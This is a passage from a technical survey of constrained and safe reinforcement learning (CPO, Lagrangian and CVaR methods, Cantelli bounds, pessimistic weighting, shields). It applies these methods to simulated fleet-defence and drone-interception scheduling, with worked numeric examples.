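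To allow for these errors, Achiam and colleagues tightened the constraint by adding to the cost at each step a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, although the true cost was close to the limit even without it. CPO approximately met its limit on every task in their experiments, which used simulated robots that ran in circles or gathered objects. A multiplier method with the same kind of trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. On one task it stayed near the limit until about iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run and its cost jumped faster than the multiplier could adjust. A starting multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments but substantially reduced reward.

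### CPO and multipliers in Safety Gym

CPO faced a harder test in Safety Gym, a suite that OpenAI announced in *Safety Gym* (2019) as a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid costly mistakes while they learn. In the accompanying study, Ray and colleagues ran CPO alongside Lagrangian versions of PPO and of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the unconstrained method from which CPO takes its trust region. CPO did not keep to its cost limits. Achiam co-wrote the study, so rivalry does not explain the result. The Lagrangian methods were not a clear success either. Kushwaha and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that the results showed "a need for stronger and/or better-tuned algorithms".

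Later researchers also found that CPO broke its cost limits. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), CPO earned the highest reward on two of four tasks but exceeded the limit on all four, which the paper attributes to approximation errors. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) tried OpenAI's implementation of CPO and left it out of their comparison because it did not respect the limits. They also found that OpenAI's Lagrangian methods oscillated unless the multiplier changed very slowly or the cost limit was very low. When the multiplier changed slowly, the policies took too long to reach the limit.

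More recent comparisons show no consistent winner. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, reports that second-order methods such as CPO earned less reward on speed-limit tasks but did better on navigation. In tests where several policies jointly control one robot, a multi-agent version of CPO had a higher average cost than a multi-agent PPO-Lagrangian on six of seven tasks. On one version of HalfCheetah, CPO's cost was 32.1 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 0.3, although CPO earned about 40 per cent more reward. On the swimming robot, CPO had the lower cost, at 20.8 compared with 59.7.

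TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a trust region with a multiplier, gave the best overall balance of reward and cost in *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of planning and scheduling problems. But in *SB-TRPO* (2025), both it and CPO often achieved safety on the harder navigation tasks by sacrificing reward, which was very low and mostly negative, while PPO-Lagrangian frequently did badly on reward, safety or both. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit, and the Lagrangian methods stayed above it. *SB-TRPO* and *SteinGate* both introduce rival methods, so their baselines may have been tuned less carefully. Even so, a designer cannot assume that CPO's bound for each update will keep cost within the limit during training, and has to measure its average cost as with any other method.

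### Limits on the worst episodes

Neither CPO's bound nor a multiplier restricts the spread of costs around the average. A chance constraint does so by requiring

P(C > d) ≤ p,

where C is the total cost of an episode and p is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding d. An equivalent form uses the value at risk (VaR), the smallest threshold that at most a fraction p of episodes exceed. The chance constraint holds exactly when the VaR is no higher than d.

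For the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction p of episodes, training programs usually use the formula

CVaR_p = min over η of { η + E[ max(0, C − η) ] / p },

which is convenient because the expectation runs over all episodes, and the program does not need to know beforehand which of them belong to the worst fraction. The VaR is a value of η that achieves the minimum.

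Suppose that 95 per cent of a vessel's crossings cost 5, 4 per cent cost 30 and 1 per cent cost 80, with d = 25 and p = 0.05. Exactly 5 per cent of crossings cost more than 25, so the policy just meets the chance constraint. The VaR is 5, and the formula gives

CVaR = 5 + (0.04 × 25 + 0.01 × 75) / 0.05 = 40,

so the policy fails a CVaR limit of 25. The reverse cannot happen. If the worst 5 per cent of episodes cost no more than 25 on average, then no more than 5 per cent can exceed 25. Designers can therefore use a CVaR limit as a stricter substitute for a chance constraint.

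A chance constraint can also apply to a vehicle's path rather than to the total cost of an episode. In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) require the state to remain in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − p. This is much stricter than requiring the same probability at each step. If each step were safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, an episode of 1,000 steps would be safe throughout only 37 per cent of the time.

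To train under this constraint, a program has to know how the probability of a safe episode changes with the network's parameters θ. Earlier methods used approximations or substituted a bound. Chen and colleagues derived an exact expression,

∇P(safe) = E[ G · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and G is 1 if every state in the episode was safe and 0 otherwise. In practice, training makes the actions in wholly safe episodes more probable. They used it successfully on a continuous navigation problem. Its weakness is that an episode yields only one yes-or-no answer about safety. A vessel that runs aground in the last second contributes the same zero as one that runs aground at once, and the expression does not identify which action was to blame.

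### How many episodes a rare event needs

If 1 per cent of episodes exceed the limit, estimating that rate with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes about 9,900 independent episodes, and at 0.1 per cent it takes about 99,900. A designer who only wants evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent needs 299 episodes in a row without a violation for 95 per cent confidence. That may be feasible for one finished policy in a simulator, but during training the policy changes after every batch, so old episodes become less and less relevant.

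Tangri and Calliess compare methods by how many episodes in a batch inform the estimate. In a batch of 1,000 episodes with p = 0.02, a CVaR estimate relies on the worst 20. A direct count of violations relies on the episodes that exceed the limit, about 10 if the true rate is 1 per cent. The other episodes contribute zeros. Under Tangri and Calliess's assumptions, the variance of each estimate, relative to the square of the quantity being estimated, is inversely proportional to the number of informative episodes. The same holds for the policy gradient, so a stricter limit gives a noisier training signal. In a batch of 30 episodes, the worst 2 per cent is less than one episode.

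### Bounding the tail with a mean and a variance

Tangri and Calliess avoid the tail and estimate the mean and variance of the episode cost, to which every episode with some cost contributes. They then use Cantelli's inequality, which applies to any distribution with a mean μ below d and a finite variance σ²:

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / ( σ² + (d − μ)² ).

For a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 5 and a limit of 25, the bound is

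25 / (25 + 15²) = 25/250 = 10 per cent.

The mean and standard deviation alone cannot give a tighter bound. If 10 per cent of episodes cost 25 and the rest cost 8⅓, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 5, and the share of episodes that reach the limit of 25 exactly equals the bound of 10 per cent. If the costs followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, only 0.13 per cent would reach it. Most real distributions are less extreme than the worst case, so the bound is usually higher than the true probability. In the vessel-crossing example, the mean is 6.75 and the standard deviation is about 8.8. Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 19 per cent, but the true probability is 5 per cent.

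To guarantee that the probability of exceeding the limit is at most p, the mean must be at least √(1/p − 1) standard deviations below the limit. For p = 0.02, that is 7 standard deviations, so with a mean of 10 and a limit of 25, the standard deviation can be at most about 2.1.

Their method, Canary, puts this requirement into a CPO-style update. CPO can only predict quantities that are sums over the steps of an episode, but variance involves the square of the total cost. Canary therefore keeps a running total y of the cost. Without discounting, a step with cost c adds c² + 2yc to the square of the total. For example, if an episode has two steps that cost 2 and then 3, they add 4 and 9 + 12 = 21, which makes 25, the square of 5. The policy network receives y as an extra input. Each update then has one linear constraint for the mean cost and one for Cantelli's inequality. If no update can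 satisfy both, Canary reduces the mean cost first.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with p = 0.02 on three simulated tasks: a four-legged robot with a limited battery, navigation among hazards, and a small grid with icy squares. They trained each method 30 times on each task. The table gives the share of episodes over the limit in the second half of training, with the average reward in brackets.

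| Method | Battery robot | Navigation | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% (81) | 1.1% (4.0) | 1.6% (0.67) |
| CPO, counting violating episodes | 3.0% (203) | 6.0% (12.1) | 4.1% (0.96) |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8% (123) | 1.5% (6.4) | 2.0% (0.93) |
| PPO with a CVaR limit and a multiplier | 4.8% (48) | 4.5% (7.3) | 35.4% (1.0) |
| PPO without a limit | 69.4% (1,321) | 51.2% (69.0) | 30.8% (1.0) |

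Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, and 82 of its 90 runs averaged 2 per cent or less, but it usually earned less reward than the other constrained methods. On the navigation task, CPO with a CVaR limit kept as many runs within the threshold as Canary did (87 per cent) and earned a higher average reward.

However, Cantelli's inequality does not guarantee the success of these runs. On the battery and navigation tasks, every run ended with the Cantelli constraint unmet. The limit was typically 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the mean, respectively, rather than the required 7, so the inequality guarantees only that violation rates are at most about 2.6 and 3.8 per cent. The measured rates were lower because real costs were less extreme than the worst case the inequality allows. Tangri and Calliess also extend CPO's per-update bound on violations to Canary, but the extended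 bound has the same (1 − γ)² in its denominator, where γ is now the discount on cost. Their experiments did not discount cost (γ = 1), which makes the bound infinite.

Assuming that the tail is normal can badly underestimate the violation rate. In the same runs, a normal distribution with the measured mean and standard deviation would have given a rate about two million times too low on the battery task.

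Canary's statistical advantage also depends on the kind of cost. Battery use accumulates in every episode, so every episode helps to estimate its mean and variance. A cost that records only collisions is almost always zero, so its estimated mean and variance depend on the same few bad episodes that a direct count would use. If a batch of 50 contains no collision, the estimated mean and variance are both zero, and so is the estimated risk. A designer can reduce the problem by recording a cost for close approaches, which are more common. The limit then applies to close approaches, and someone has to establish how well they predict collisions.

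### Giving poor episodes more weight

Markowitz and colleagues, most of them at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which has also worked on fleet defence, changed the objective instead of the constraint. Ordinary policy-gradient training gives every episode equal weight. Their method, Constrained, Risk-Sensitive Proximal policy optimization (CRiSP), ranks the episodes in each batch by total reward and gives the poor ones more influence on the update. For an episode at rank fraction u, where 0 is the worst and 1 the best, the weight is approximately proportional to

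exp( −κz − κ²/2 ),

where z is the point below which a fraction u of a standard normal distribution lies, and κ sets the degree of pessimism. With κ = 0.5, their main setting, an episode at the 10th percentile has a weight of about 1.67, the median episode 0.88 and one at the 90th percentile 0.46. Poor episodes thus count up to a few times as much as good ones, but the good ones still matter. A CVaR objective, by comparison, would discard everything outside the worst fraction.

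CRiSP also adds a Lagrange multiplier, which it adjusts after each batch as RCPO does, so the limit still applies to an average. A CRiSP policy may well have fewer disastrous episodes, but the method does not limit their number or severity.

The experiments covered six Safety Gym environments, in which two simulated robots, a simple point and a wheeled car, each had to reach goals, press buttons and push a box among the suite's densest obstacles. Every batch contained 30 episodes, and each result came from five training runs. With a fixed penalty for each harmful event instead of a cost limit, pessimistic weighting gave more total reward and less cost than PPO and TRPO in five environments. In the sixth, it needed a milder setting, κ = 0.25, to do so. In tests on 1,000 episodes per trained policy, switching from equal to pessimistic weighting raised average total reward from 15.6 to 17.9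 on the point robot's goal task and from 4.1 to 9.3 on its pushing task.

For the constrained comparison, Markowitz and colleagues set each limit at half the cost of a policy trained without regard to cost. At the same average cost, CRiSP earned more reward in all six environments than RCPO with PPO updates, RCPO with TRPO updates and First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS). It ran about 16 per cent slower because it had to collect and sort whole episodes.

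A policy trained pessimistically explores more, because emphasising bad outcomes slows the usual decline in the randomness of its actions. Exploration cannot fully explain the results, however, because FOCOPS kept its policies even more random and earned less. Markowitz and colleagues think that continually focusing on the worst current behaviour also helps, because training moves on to the next weakness once the policy has corrected one. But with only 30 episodes in a batch, a failure that occurs once in a thousand crossings is absent from about 97 per cent of batches, and weighting cannot emphasise it in those batches.

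## Fleet defence as a constrained scheduling problem

A fleet-defence scheduler has to protect the ships throughout a raid and leave enough stock for the next one. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) formulated this as a constrained problem in which the agent, or trained controller, must use as little stock as possible while keeping the average time before a threat reaches the fleet above a minimum. Because the constraint applies to an average, it permits some early failures. How many depends on easily overlooked details, such as when the simulation stops.

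### The scheduler before it had a limit

The laboratory presented its first agent in 2022. It trained the agent with PPO in the Schedule Evaluation Simulation (SEvSim), which the researchers built with extensive advice from subject-matter experts. SEvSim generates random raids against a group of ships and includes rules that restrict how the ships' defences can work together. These rules are part of the simulated world, so the agent cannot break them, unlike a cost limit, which a policy can exceed and must be trained to respect.

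The network receives each threat as a list of numbers describing how different scheduling actions would probably affect that threat. The program places each list in one of several input slots at random, presumably so that the network does not learn to treat the first slot as special. Because the simulator projects the effects of each action, the network has less to learn, but its choices can only be as good as those projections.

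The trained agent stopped threats reliably and conserved inventory. However, PPO has no cost limit, so the reward had to set the balance between the two. The researchers listed safety assurances, human involvement and learning after deployment among the problems still to solve.

A later APL study dealt with changes in the fleet, since retraining an agent every time a ship joins, leaves or changes position would be impractical. The researchers used domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions during training, and changed the network's structure and its description of threats. The study covered changes in the number of ships, their positions, orientations and inventories, and the mix of threats, whose type could be uncertain. In a realistic simulator, the extended agent handled a wide variety of these changes with little loss of performance. These methods made the agent more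 versatile but did not add a limit on its behaviour.

### Protection as the limit, inventory as the objective

Markowitz (2024), in *Constrained deep reinforcement learning for maritime platform defense*, added one. The raids are persistent, and the problem is to

minimise E[ inventory spent ] subject to E[ T ] ≥ F,

where T is the time before a threat hits the fleet and F is the floor. Reversing the sign turns the floor into an ordinary cost limit, E[ −T ] ≤ −F.

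In most constrained problems, the agent is rewarded for the task and limited in the harm it does or the resources it uses. Here it must meet a protection requirement and is rewarded for saving inventory, so it gains from every unit saved but not from extra time above F. If inventory were the limit instead, the agent would use its whole allowance whenever that added a little more protection.

*Resource Allocation for Multi-target Radar Tracking via Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lu and Gursoy, does the opposite, limiting the resource and optimising the outcome. Its controller divides a radar's time among several manoeuvring targets and tracks them as accurately as it can within a time budget. It learns its multiplier and its network together. The budget works well as a limit because the controller sets the amount of time it allocates, so that amount is known immediately. How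 long a fleet will last is not known in advance, so a designer can check the APL floor only by averaging over many simulated raids.

Markowitz calls his method a dual optimisation strategy, which suggests a Lagrange multiplier. In that case the agent trains on

λ·T − (inventory spent),

and λ, which rises while the average time is below F, is the number of units of inventory that one more minute is worth.

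In tests with varying arrangements of several ships, Markowitz found that he could tune the strategy to make the agent much more efficient with very little loss of reliability. He could also tune it to stay close to the specified minimum reliability and use even fewer resources. The abstract, the only part of the study that is free to read, gives no figures for the savings or the loss of reliability.

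The second setting follows from the formulation, since an agent with time to spare can usually save something by giving up that time. A designer could obtain the first by setting the floor just below what the agent achieves when it ignores inventory, or perhaps by letting λ fall only slowly once the agent meets the floor. The choice matters if the simulator is too optimistic, because an agent that sits exactly on its floor in simulation will break it when real raids are slightly harder, while an agent well above the floor has some room for error.

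### Learning to defend before learning to save

Markowitz stresses that the inventory objective is added only after the agent has learned to meet the floor consistently. This order probably matters because an untrained agent can immediately use less inventory by doing nothing, while effective defence takes a long time to learn.

Suppose, for example, that an undefended fleet lasts 20 minutes, the floor is 100 minutes, and each unit of inventory adds 5 minutes on average. Using a unit then changes the agent's score by 5λ − 1, so defence raises the score only if λ is above 0.2. If λ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.0001, the 80-minute shortfall raises λ by 0.008 at each update, and λ takes 25 updates to reach 0.2. Until then, training teaches the agent to hold its resources back, and by the end it may choose defensive actions so rarely that it has almost no successful defence to learn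 from. A higher starting value of λ would help, but the designer would have to guess how much weight to give each minute before seeing any competent defence.

Training in stages avoids this guess at the start. The first stage rewards protection alone, and the second adds inventory to the objective, starting from a policy that already meets the floor. The weight on protection, λ, must still be high enough when the second stage begins. With the same figures, restarting λ at 0.1 would immediately reward the agent for abandoning the defence it had just learned.

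The first stage also tests whether the floor is realistic. If training for protection alone cannot reach 100 minutes, either the floor is infeasible or the training is inadequate, and the designer learns this before adding the inventory objective. If both objectives were present from the start, λ would keep rising and the cause would be harder to identify.

The order of training doesn't guarantee that the agent stays above the floor during the second stage. The agent may save too many units before the multiplier adjusts. It may also keep wasting units as it learned to in the first stage, when using them carried no penalty.

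### What a floor of 100 minutes allows

This example is also invented and does not describe any APL agent. Suppose the floor is 100 minutes. A steady policy lasts exactly 100 minutes in every raid. An uneven policy lasts 110 minutes in nine raids and 10 minutes in the tenth, so its average is (9 × 110 + 10)/10 = 100. Both policies comply, but under the uneven policy one raid in ten reaches the ships after only 10 minutes.

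Minimising inventory use can favour the uneven policy. Suppose an extra minute uses one unit of inventory in each of the nine ordinary raids and three units in the harder tenth raid. Moving from the steady policy to the uneven one adds 10 minutes to each ordinary raid, which uses 90 more units, and takes 90 minutes from the hard raid, which saves 270. Over ten raids, the uneven policy uses 180 fewer units for the same average time. Because the multiplier gives every minute the same value, an agent trained this way has an incentive to add minutes where they use the least inventory and to give up early in the raids that are hardest to survive.

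The same can happen across fleet layouts. If training draws ten layouts equally often, a policy that averages 105 minutes in nine of them and 55 in the tenth meets an overall floor of 100, even though it falls 45 minutes short in the tenth. Ensuring that the floor holds for each layout requires a separate constraint for each.

The length of the simulation matters as well. A simulated raid has to stop at some point even if nothing has reached the ships. If it stops at 110 minutes, a fleet that could have held out all day records 110. Let H be this cap, and suppose that a share q of raids fail at t minutes while the rest reach the cap. The average is then (1 − q)·H + q·t, which meets the floor F as long as

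q ≤ (H − F)/(H − t).

With F = 100 and t = 10, the cap has a large effect:

| Simulation stops at | Largest share of raids that can fail at 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| 100 minutes | none |
| 110 minutes | 10% |
| 200 minutes | 53% |
| 1,000 minutes | 91% |

A floor on average time means little unless the designer also states the cap. With a cap of 1,000 minutes, a policy can lose nine raids out of ten almost immediately and still meet a floor of 100 minutes, because the tenth raid can last long enough to bring the average up to 100. A cap just above the floor makes the average constraint behave almost like a tail constraint, and a cap below 100 minutes makes the floor impossible to meet.

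A short cap hides what would have happened next. An agent that uses its last resource in minute 109 records the same 110 minutes as one that still has half its stock. The inventory objective partly corrects for this by favouring the agent with stock remaining, but it doesn't measure whether that stock would have been enough for another hour.

*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) distinguishes two objectives that an average time can conflate. In its model, a defender assigns resources in rounds, and each threat needs some minimum number of them before it is neutralised. The defender can minimise the expected number of rounds until every threat has received enough, or maximise the probability of finishing by a fixed deadline. The paper recommends the second objective when a single surviving threat could be catastrophic. The two are linked because the expected number of rounds is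 the sum, over all deadlines, of the probability of missing each one.

That fact holds for any duration in whole units, including the time a fleet lasts:

E[ T ] = P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + …

For the steady policy, the first 100 terms are 1 and the rest are 0. For the uneven policy, the first 10 terms are 1, the next 100 are 0.9 and the rest are 0. Both add up to 100. A floor on the average therefore constrains the sum but lets the agent move probability from one deadline to another.

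If a particular deadline matters, the designer can limit how often the fleet fails before it. For example, the designer can require the fleet to last more than 60 minutes in at least 95 per cent of raids. The steady policy meets this requirement, but the uneven one lasts that long in only 90 per cent of raids. The designer can enforce the limit with a multiplier by recording a cost of 1 for each raid in which the fleet fails too soon, although rare failures again need large batches to estimate. Pessimistic weighting, as in the CRiSP method of Markowitz and colleagues, would also give more weight in training to the one raid in ten in which the uneven policy fails early, but it would not limit how often such raids occur.

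### Drone defence without a cost limit

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) reports more complete figures for a related problem. Palmas trained an agent to choose which of 50 simulated drones each of four defensive units should target. The drones head towards an area containing three protected zones of different value. The agent receives noisy drone positions and sometimes the wrong drone type, and it cannot observe which zone a drone is heading for.

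The reward is zero unless a drone hits a zone. Each hit subtracts the drone's destructive power multiplied by the zone's value, and the program divides the total by the damage the swarm would do if every drone reached its target. A perfect defence therefore scores 0 and the worst possible outcome scores −1. The reward is the only measure of harm, with no separate cost and no limit on damage to any one zone.

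Palmas trained the agent with PPO for 80 million steps and added an action mask, which removes some choices before the policy selects one. For each defensive unit, the mask rules out drones that are already out of action or have hit a target. With the mask, training needed about a tenth as much experience. The policy cannot select a masked action at any step, during training or afterwards. But this mask removes only pointless actions, so it speeds up learning without placing any bound on harm. Researchers working with the German armed forces have proposed masks for a stricter purpose, to keep simulated agents within an operational plan while they test it for weaknesses.

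Over 500 simulated attacks, the agent allowed average damage of 40.70 per cent, compared with 52.14 per cent for a hand-written rule, a reduction of about 22 per cent. The units also spent more of their time tracking targets (66.81 per cent, compared with 53.29) and were in use more (63.29 per cent, compared with 54.99). Palmas counts the higher use as an improvement, but in the APL formulation it would be a drawback. The two differ because the simulated drone-defence units recharge after each use and never run out, whereas a ship at sea has a finite stock.

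The hand-written rule may be a weak baseline. It adds up a drone's distances to the three zones, each divided by the zone's value and radius, and gives priority to drones with a low total. Dividing by value makes the distance to a valuable zone count for less. With the values and radii in the experiment, a metre of distance to the least valuable zone affects the total ten times as much as a metre to the most valuable one. If the program follows the printed formula, the rule tends to prioritise drones near the least valuable zone, and a better rule might have closed some of the gap.

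The drones also follow routes fixed in advance and do not react to the defence. An average of 40.70 per cent does not show how often the most valuable zone suffers heavy damage. The designer could easily add a constraint by recording damage to that zone as a separate cost and limiting either its average or the share of attacks in which it exceeds some amount.

### How constrained algorithms cope with schedules

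Civilian scheduling problems give some idea of how well constrained algorithms would handle such a task. *SafeOR-Gym* contains nine environments drawn from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation. Like fleet defence, they involve scarce resources, decisions that tie up equipment, and delayed consequences. In the production-scheduling environments, for instance, a batch started now occupies equipment for several periods, and a shortage it causes may appear only when an order is due.

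Most of the environments are deterministic, so a conventional optimisation program can calculate the highest reward achievable within the constraints, which gives researchers a useful benchmark. Random raids do not provide one. Researchers can tell whether an APL agent uses less inventory than its predecessor, but it is much harder to tell how much a perfect scheduler would save.

The study tested eight algorithms with a cost limit of 25. It counted an environment as solved to "reasonable optimality" if an algorithm's reward was within 35 per cent of the best possible and its cost was below the limit. This standard is lenient, since a fleet scheduler that used a third more inventory than necessary might pass it.

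At least one algorithm solved the environments for inventory management, equipment maintenance, power-plant scheduling and grid storage, but none solved blending or either production-scheduling network. These networks are small, with three tasks, three pieces of equipment and 30 time periods, yet every algorithm learned slowly on them. TRPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit most often, in five environments, while an algorithm whose multiplier used PID control met it in only one. That algorithm also learned from stored past experience, unlike TRPO-Lagrangian, so PID control may not be the reason it did worse.

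*SafeOR-Gym* attributes the difficulty to the structure of schedules. A slightly larger batch can exceed the available stock or delay the next task and so make a feasible plan infeasible, whereas turning a robot's wheels slightly more usually changes the outcome only slightly. These abrupt changes make policy-gradient updates unstable and multipliers noisy. Feedback also arrives late, so the algorithm has to work out which of many earlier decisions caused a violation.

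In fleet defence, too, an assignment either happens or it doesn't, and a resource committed to one threat may be unavailable for another. The APL agents did learn useful schedules, perhaps partly because their network receives the projected effect of each action instead of the threats' raw positions. The simulator therefore computes part of what a network in *SafeOR-Gym* has to learn.

In each of the solved environments, at least one algorithm also had a large gap between its results in the last round of training and its results in evaluation. A gap counted as large only if the figures differed by more than 100 and by more than 30 per cent. One multiplier method had a gap this large in its cost on power-plant scheduling, even though that environment is deterministic and had not changed. One possible explanation is that policies choose actions partly at random during training but often take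 their most probable action in evaluation, so they behave differently. Evaluators of a fleet scheduler would therefore have to test the exact version that goes to sea, with the same way of choosing actions, rather than rely on a low cost at the end of training.

In a second version of the maintenance environment, machines fail at random. Most algorithms performed about as well there as in the deterministic version, although some varied more between episodes. Randomness alone may therefore be less of an obstacle than abrupt changes in what is feasible. But each result is an average of only 10 evaluation episodes, too few to show whether the algorithms occasionally fail badly.

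### Advice to a human commander

Markowitz speculates that his method could provide a "tunable, trustworthy artificial assistant" for the people who schedule a fleet's defences. Palmas also intends his agent to support human decisions, by giving operators a ranked list of threats to approve or change. *Decision Support for Submarine Torpedo Countermeasures using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, 2026) describes a similar role for a system in which one agent selects among several specialised agents and presents the commander with a plan.

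The navy has also tried similar planning software that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Johns Hopkins APL installed a prototype on the cruiser USS Bunker Hill to get the crew's feedback. Before an attack, the tool shows the crew how their planned defence would perform and advises them on how much inventory to hold back. They have time to question that advice, but would have much less with a scheduler that works during a raid. Palmas's simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and the agent can reassign all four units at every step. Nobody could review each of those choices, so in practice an operator would have to approve a general priority and let the software handle the details.

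The average time in simulation is measured with the agent carrying out its own decisions, so the floor may not hold when an officer is in charge. If the officer overrides some decisions, the fleet reaches situations that the agent would have avoided, and its average time may rise or fall. An officer who recognises an unusual raid could prevent the kind of early failure that an average constraint permits, while one who hesitates could cause it. To establish a floor for the officer and the agent together, evaluators would have to run raids with officers taking part, which is much slower than running the simulator alone.

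"Tunable" could mean that the designer sets the floor before training or that the commander adjusts it at sea. Adjusting it at sea would require either a set of agents trained at different floors or one network that takes the floor, or λ, as an input. The commander would also need to know what the setting controls, because "at least 100 minutes on average" describes both the steady and the uneven policy. A display of the chance of lasting 30, 60 and 90 minutes would distinguish them, showing 100 per cent at each time for the steady policy and 90 per cent for the uneven one.

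## Shields that block forbidden actions

A minimum average survival time allows a few bad raids, but a vessel barred from an exclusion zone must stay out at every step. A shield enforces this kind of state-wise constraint from outside the policy, using a model of the environment to identify and block actions that could make a violation unavoidable. The guarantee holds from the first step of training, however well the policy has learned, but it depends on the accuracy of the model.

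### From a rule to a list of safe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. The shield's designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. Its operator G means "at every step from now on", so G(distance > 0) means that a boat must never reach the zone. Rules can also refer to the past. In the paper's running example, a hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

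The simplified model, or abstraction, has finitely many states and describes what the shield could observe after each action. It needs no probabilities and can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must allow for everything the real environment can do. In the tank's abstraction, inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second. The abstraction omits the heater's energy use, which the policy has to learn about on its own.

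A program then combines the rule and the abstraction into a game. At each turn, the environment produces any observation that the abstraction allows, and the controller chooses an action. The controller wins if the rule is never broken. To solve the game, the program starts with every state that satisfies the rule and repeatedly removes those from which no action is certain to stay within the set, until no more can be removed. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to stay inside it. The tank's shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve is allowed to close again. The game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

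In a simpler example, a boat is 4 cells from an exclusion zone and moving towards it at 2 cells a step. Before each move it can raise its speed by 1, hold it or lower it by 1, and it can move backwards. It enters the zone when the distance reaches zero.

If the boat accelerates, it moves 3 cells and is still 1 cell away, at speed 3. Even with full braking, its next move is 2 cells, so it cannot avoid entering. If it holds its speed, it ends up 2 cells away at speed 2. It can then brake twice, moving 1 cell and then none, and stop 1 cell short. If it brakes immediately, it is 3 cells away at speed 1 and can stop at the next step. The shield therefore blocks only acceleration.

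In general, a boat at speed v that brakes at every step covers another

(v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2

cells before it stops, so the winning region contains the states whose distance is greater than this. The program finds the region without the formula. In the first round it removes states such as 1 cell at speed 2, where even braking enters the zone. In the second it removes 3 cells at speed 3, because braking from there leads to 1 cell at speed 2.

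### Before or after the policy

The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions before the policy chooses. The boat's policy would then choose between holding speed and braking. If the rule depends on the past, the policy also needs the shield's internal state, such as the time since the valve last moved, as an input.

Alternatively, the policy chooses freely and the shield replaces any unsafe action. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. This works even with a trained policy that was never designed for a shield. However, the shield has to stay in place after training because the policy may still choose unsafe actions.

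A shield that acts before the agent chooses uses an action mask, but not every mask is a shield. Palmas's mask for drone defence removed only pointless targets. Even a mask that removed every action that enters the zone on the next move would still let the boat accelerate until it could no longer avoid the zone. A shield uses the solved game, which accounts for all later moves, to decide which actions to remove.

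Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds on every run and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only when some environment that fits the abstraction would make that action risky whatever the policy did afterwards.

The tests covered small grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari submarine game and the water tank. The car, driven by a neural network, never crashed with a shield but was still crashing at the end of training without one. Shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. In the grid worlds, though, the abstraction was exact, so those results don't show how a shield performs when its model is wrong.

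### A current that the model leaves out

Suppose a current carries the boat 1 extra cell towards the zone at every step, but the shield's abstraction leaves out the current. The table shows the boat's position after its first move.

| Action | New speed | Distance in still water | Can it still stay out? | Distance with the current | Can it still stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3 | 1 | no | 0 | no, it has entered |
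| Hold speed | 2 | 2 | yes | 1 | no |
| Brake | 1 | 3 | yes | 2 | yes |

The shield permits the boat to hold its speed of 2, and with the current this leaves it 1 cell from the zone. No safe action then remains. Even if the boat brakes to speed 1, the current adds 1, so it moves 2 cells and enters the zone.

The proof assumes that the abstraction includes every sequence of observations the real environment can produce. In the abstraction, a boat that holds speed 2 from 4 cells away must next be 2 cells away, but the real boat is 1 cell away. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply to this stretch of water. Only that assumption was false. The rule was right, the program solved the game correctly, the sensors gave the true distance, and the shield blocked every action that was unsafe in its model.

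The shield may also stop blocking unsafe actions at this point. Alshiekh and colleagues count any observation that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the controller, since the controller only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. Every later action then counts as safe, so a shield built exactly this way would let the boat accelerate. An engineer could use the contradiction to trigger an alarm or emergency braking, although for this boat the contradiction appears one step too late.

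The obvious fix is to let the current in the abstraction be either 0 or 1 at each step. From 4 cells away at speed 2, the new shield permits only braking. This keeps the boat safe with or without the current, but in still water the shield also forbids holding speed, even though that would be safe. The proof of minimal interference does not rule this out, because it shows only that the shield blocks no more than safety requires in the abstraction. As a designer adds conditions to the abstraction, the shield blocks more useful actions.

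### Limiting the probability of a violation

If a rare gust could push the boat into the zone from anywhere, no action would be certain to keep it out, so the winning region would be empty. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) instead cap the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at a chosen value p. Their program first estimates β(s), the lowest probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from state s. The program can't compute this exactly, so it uses an algorithm that never underestimates β.

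The shield then adds to each state a risk allowance q, which starts at p. With every action, the agent also chooses an allowance for each possible next state. The average of these allowances, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed q, and no allowance may be lower than β for its state.

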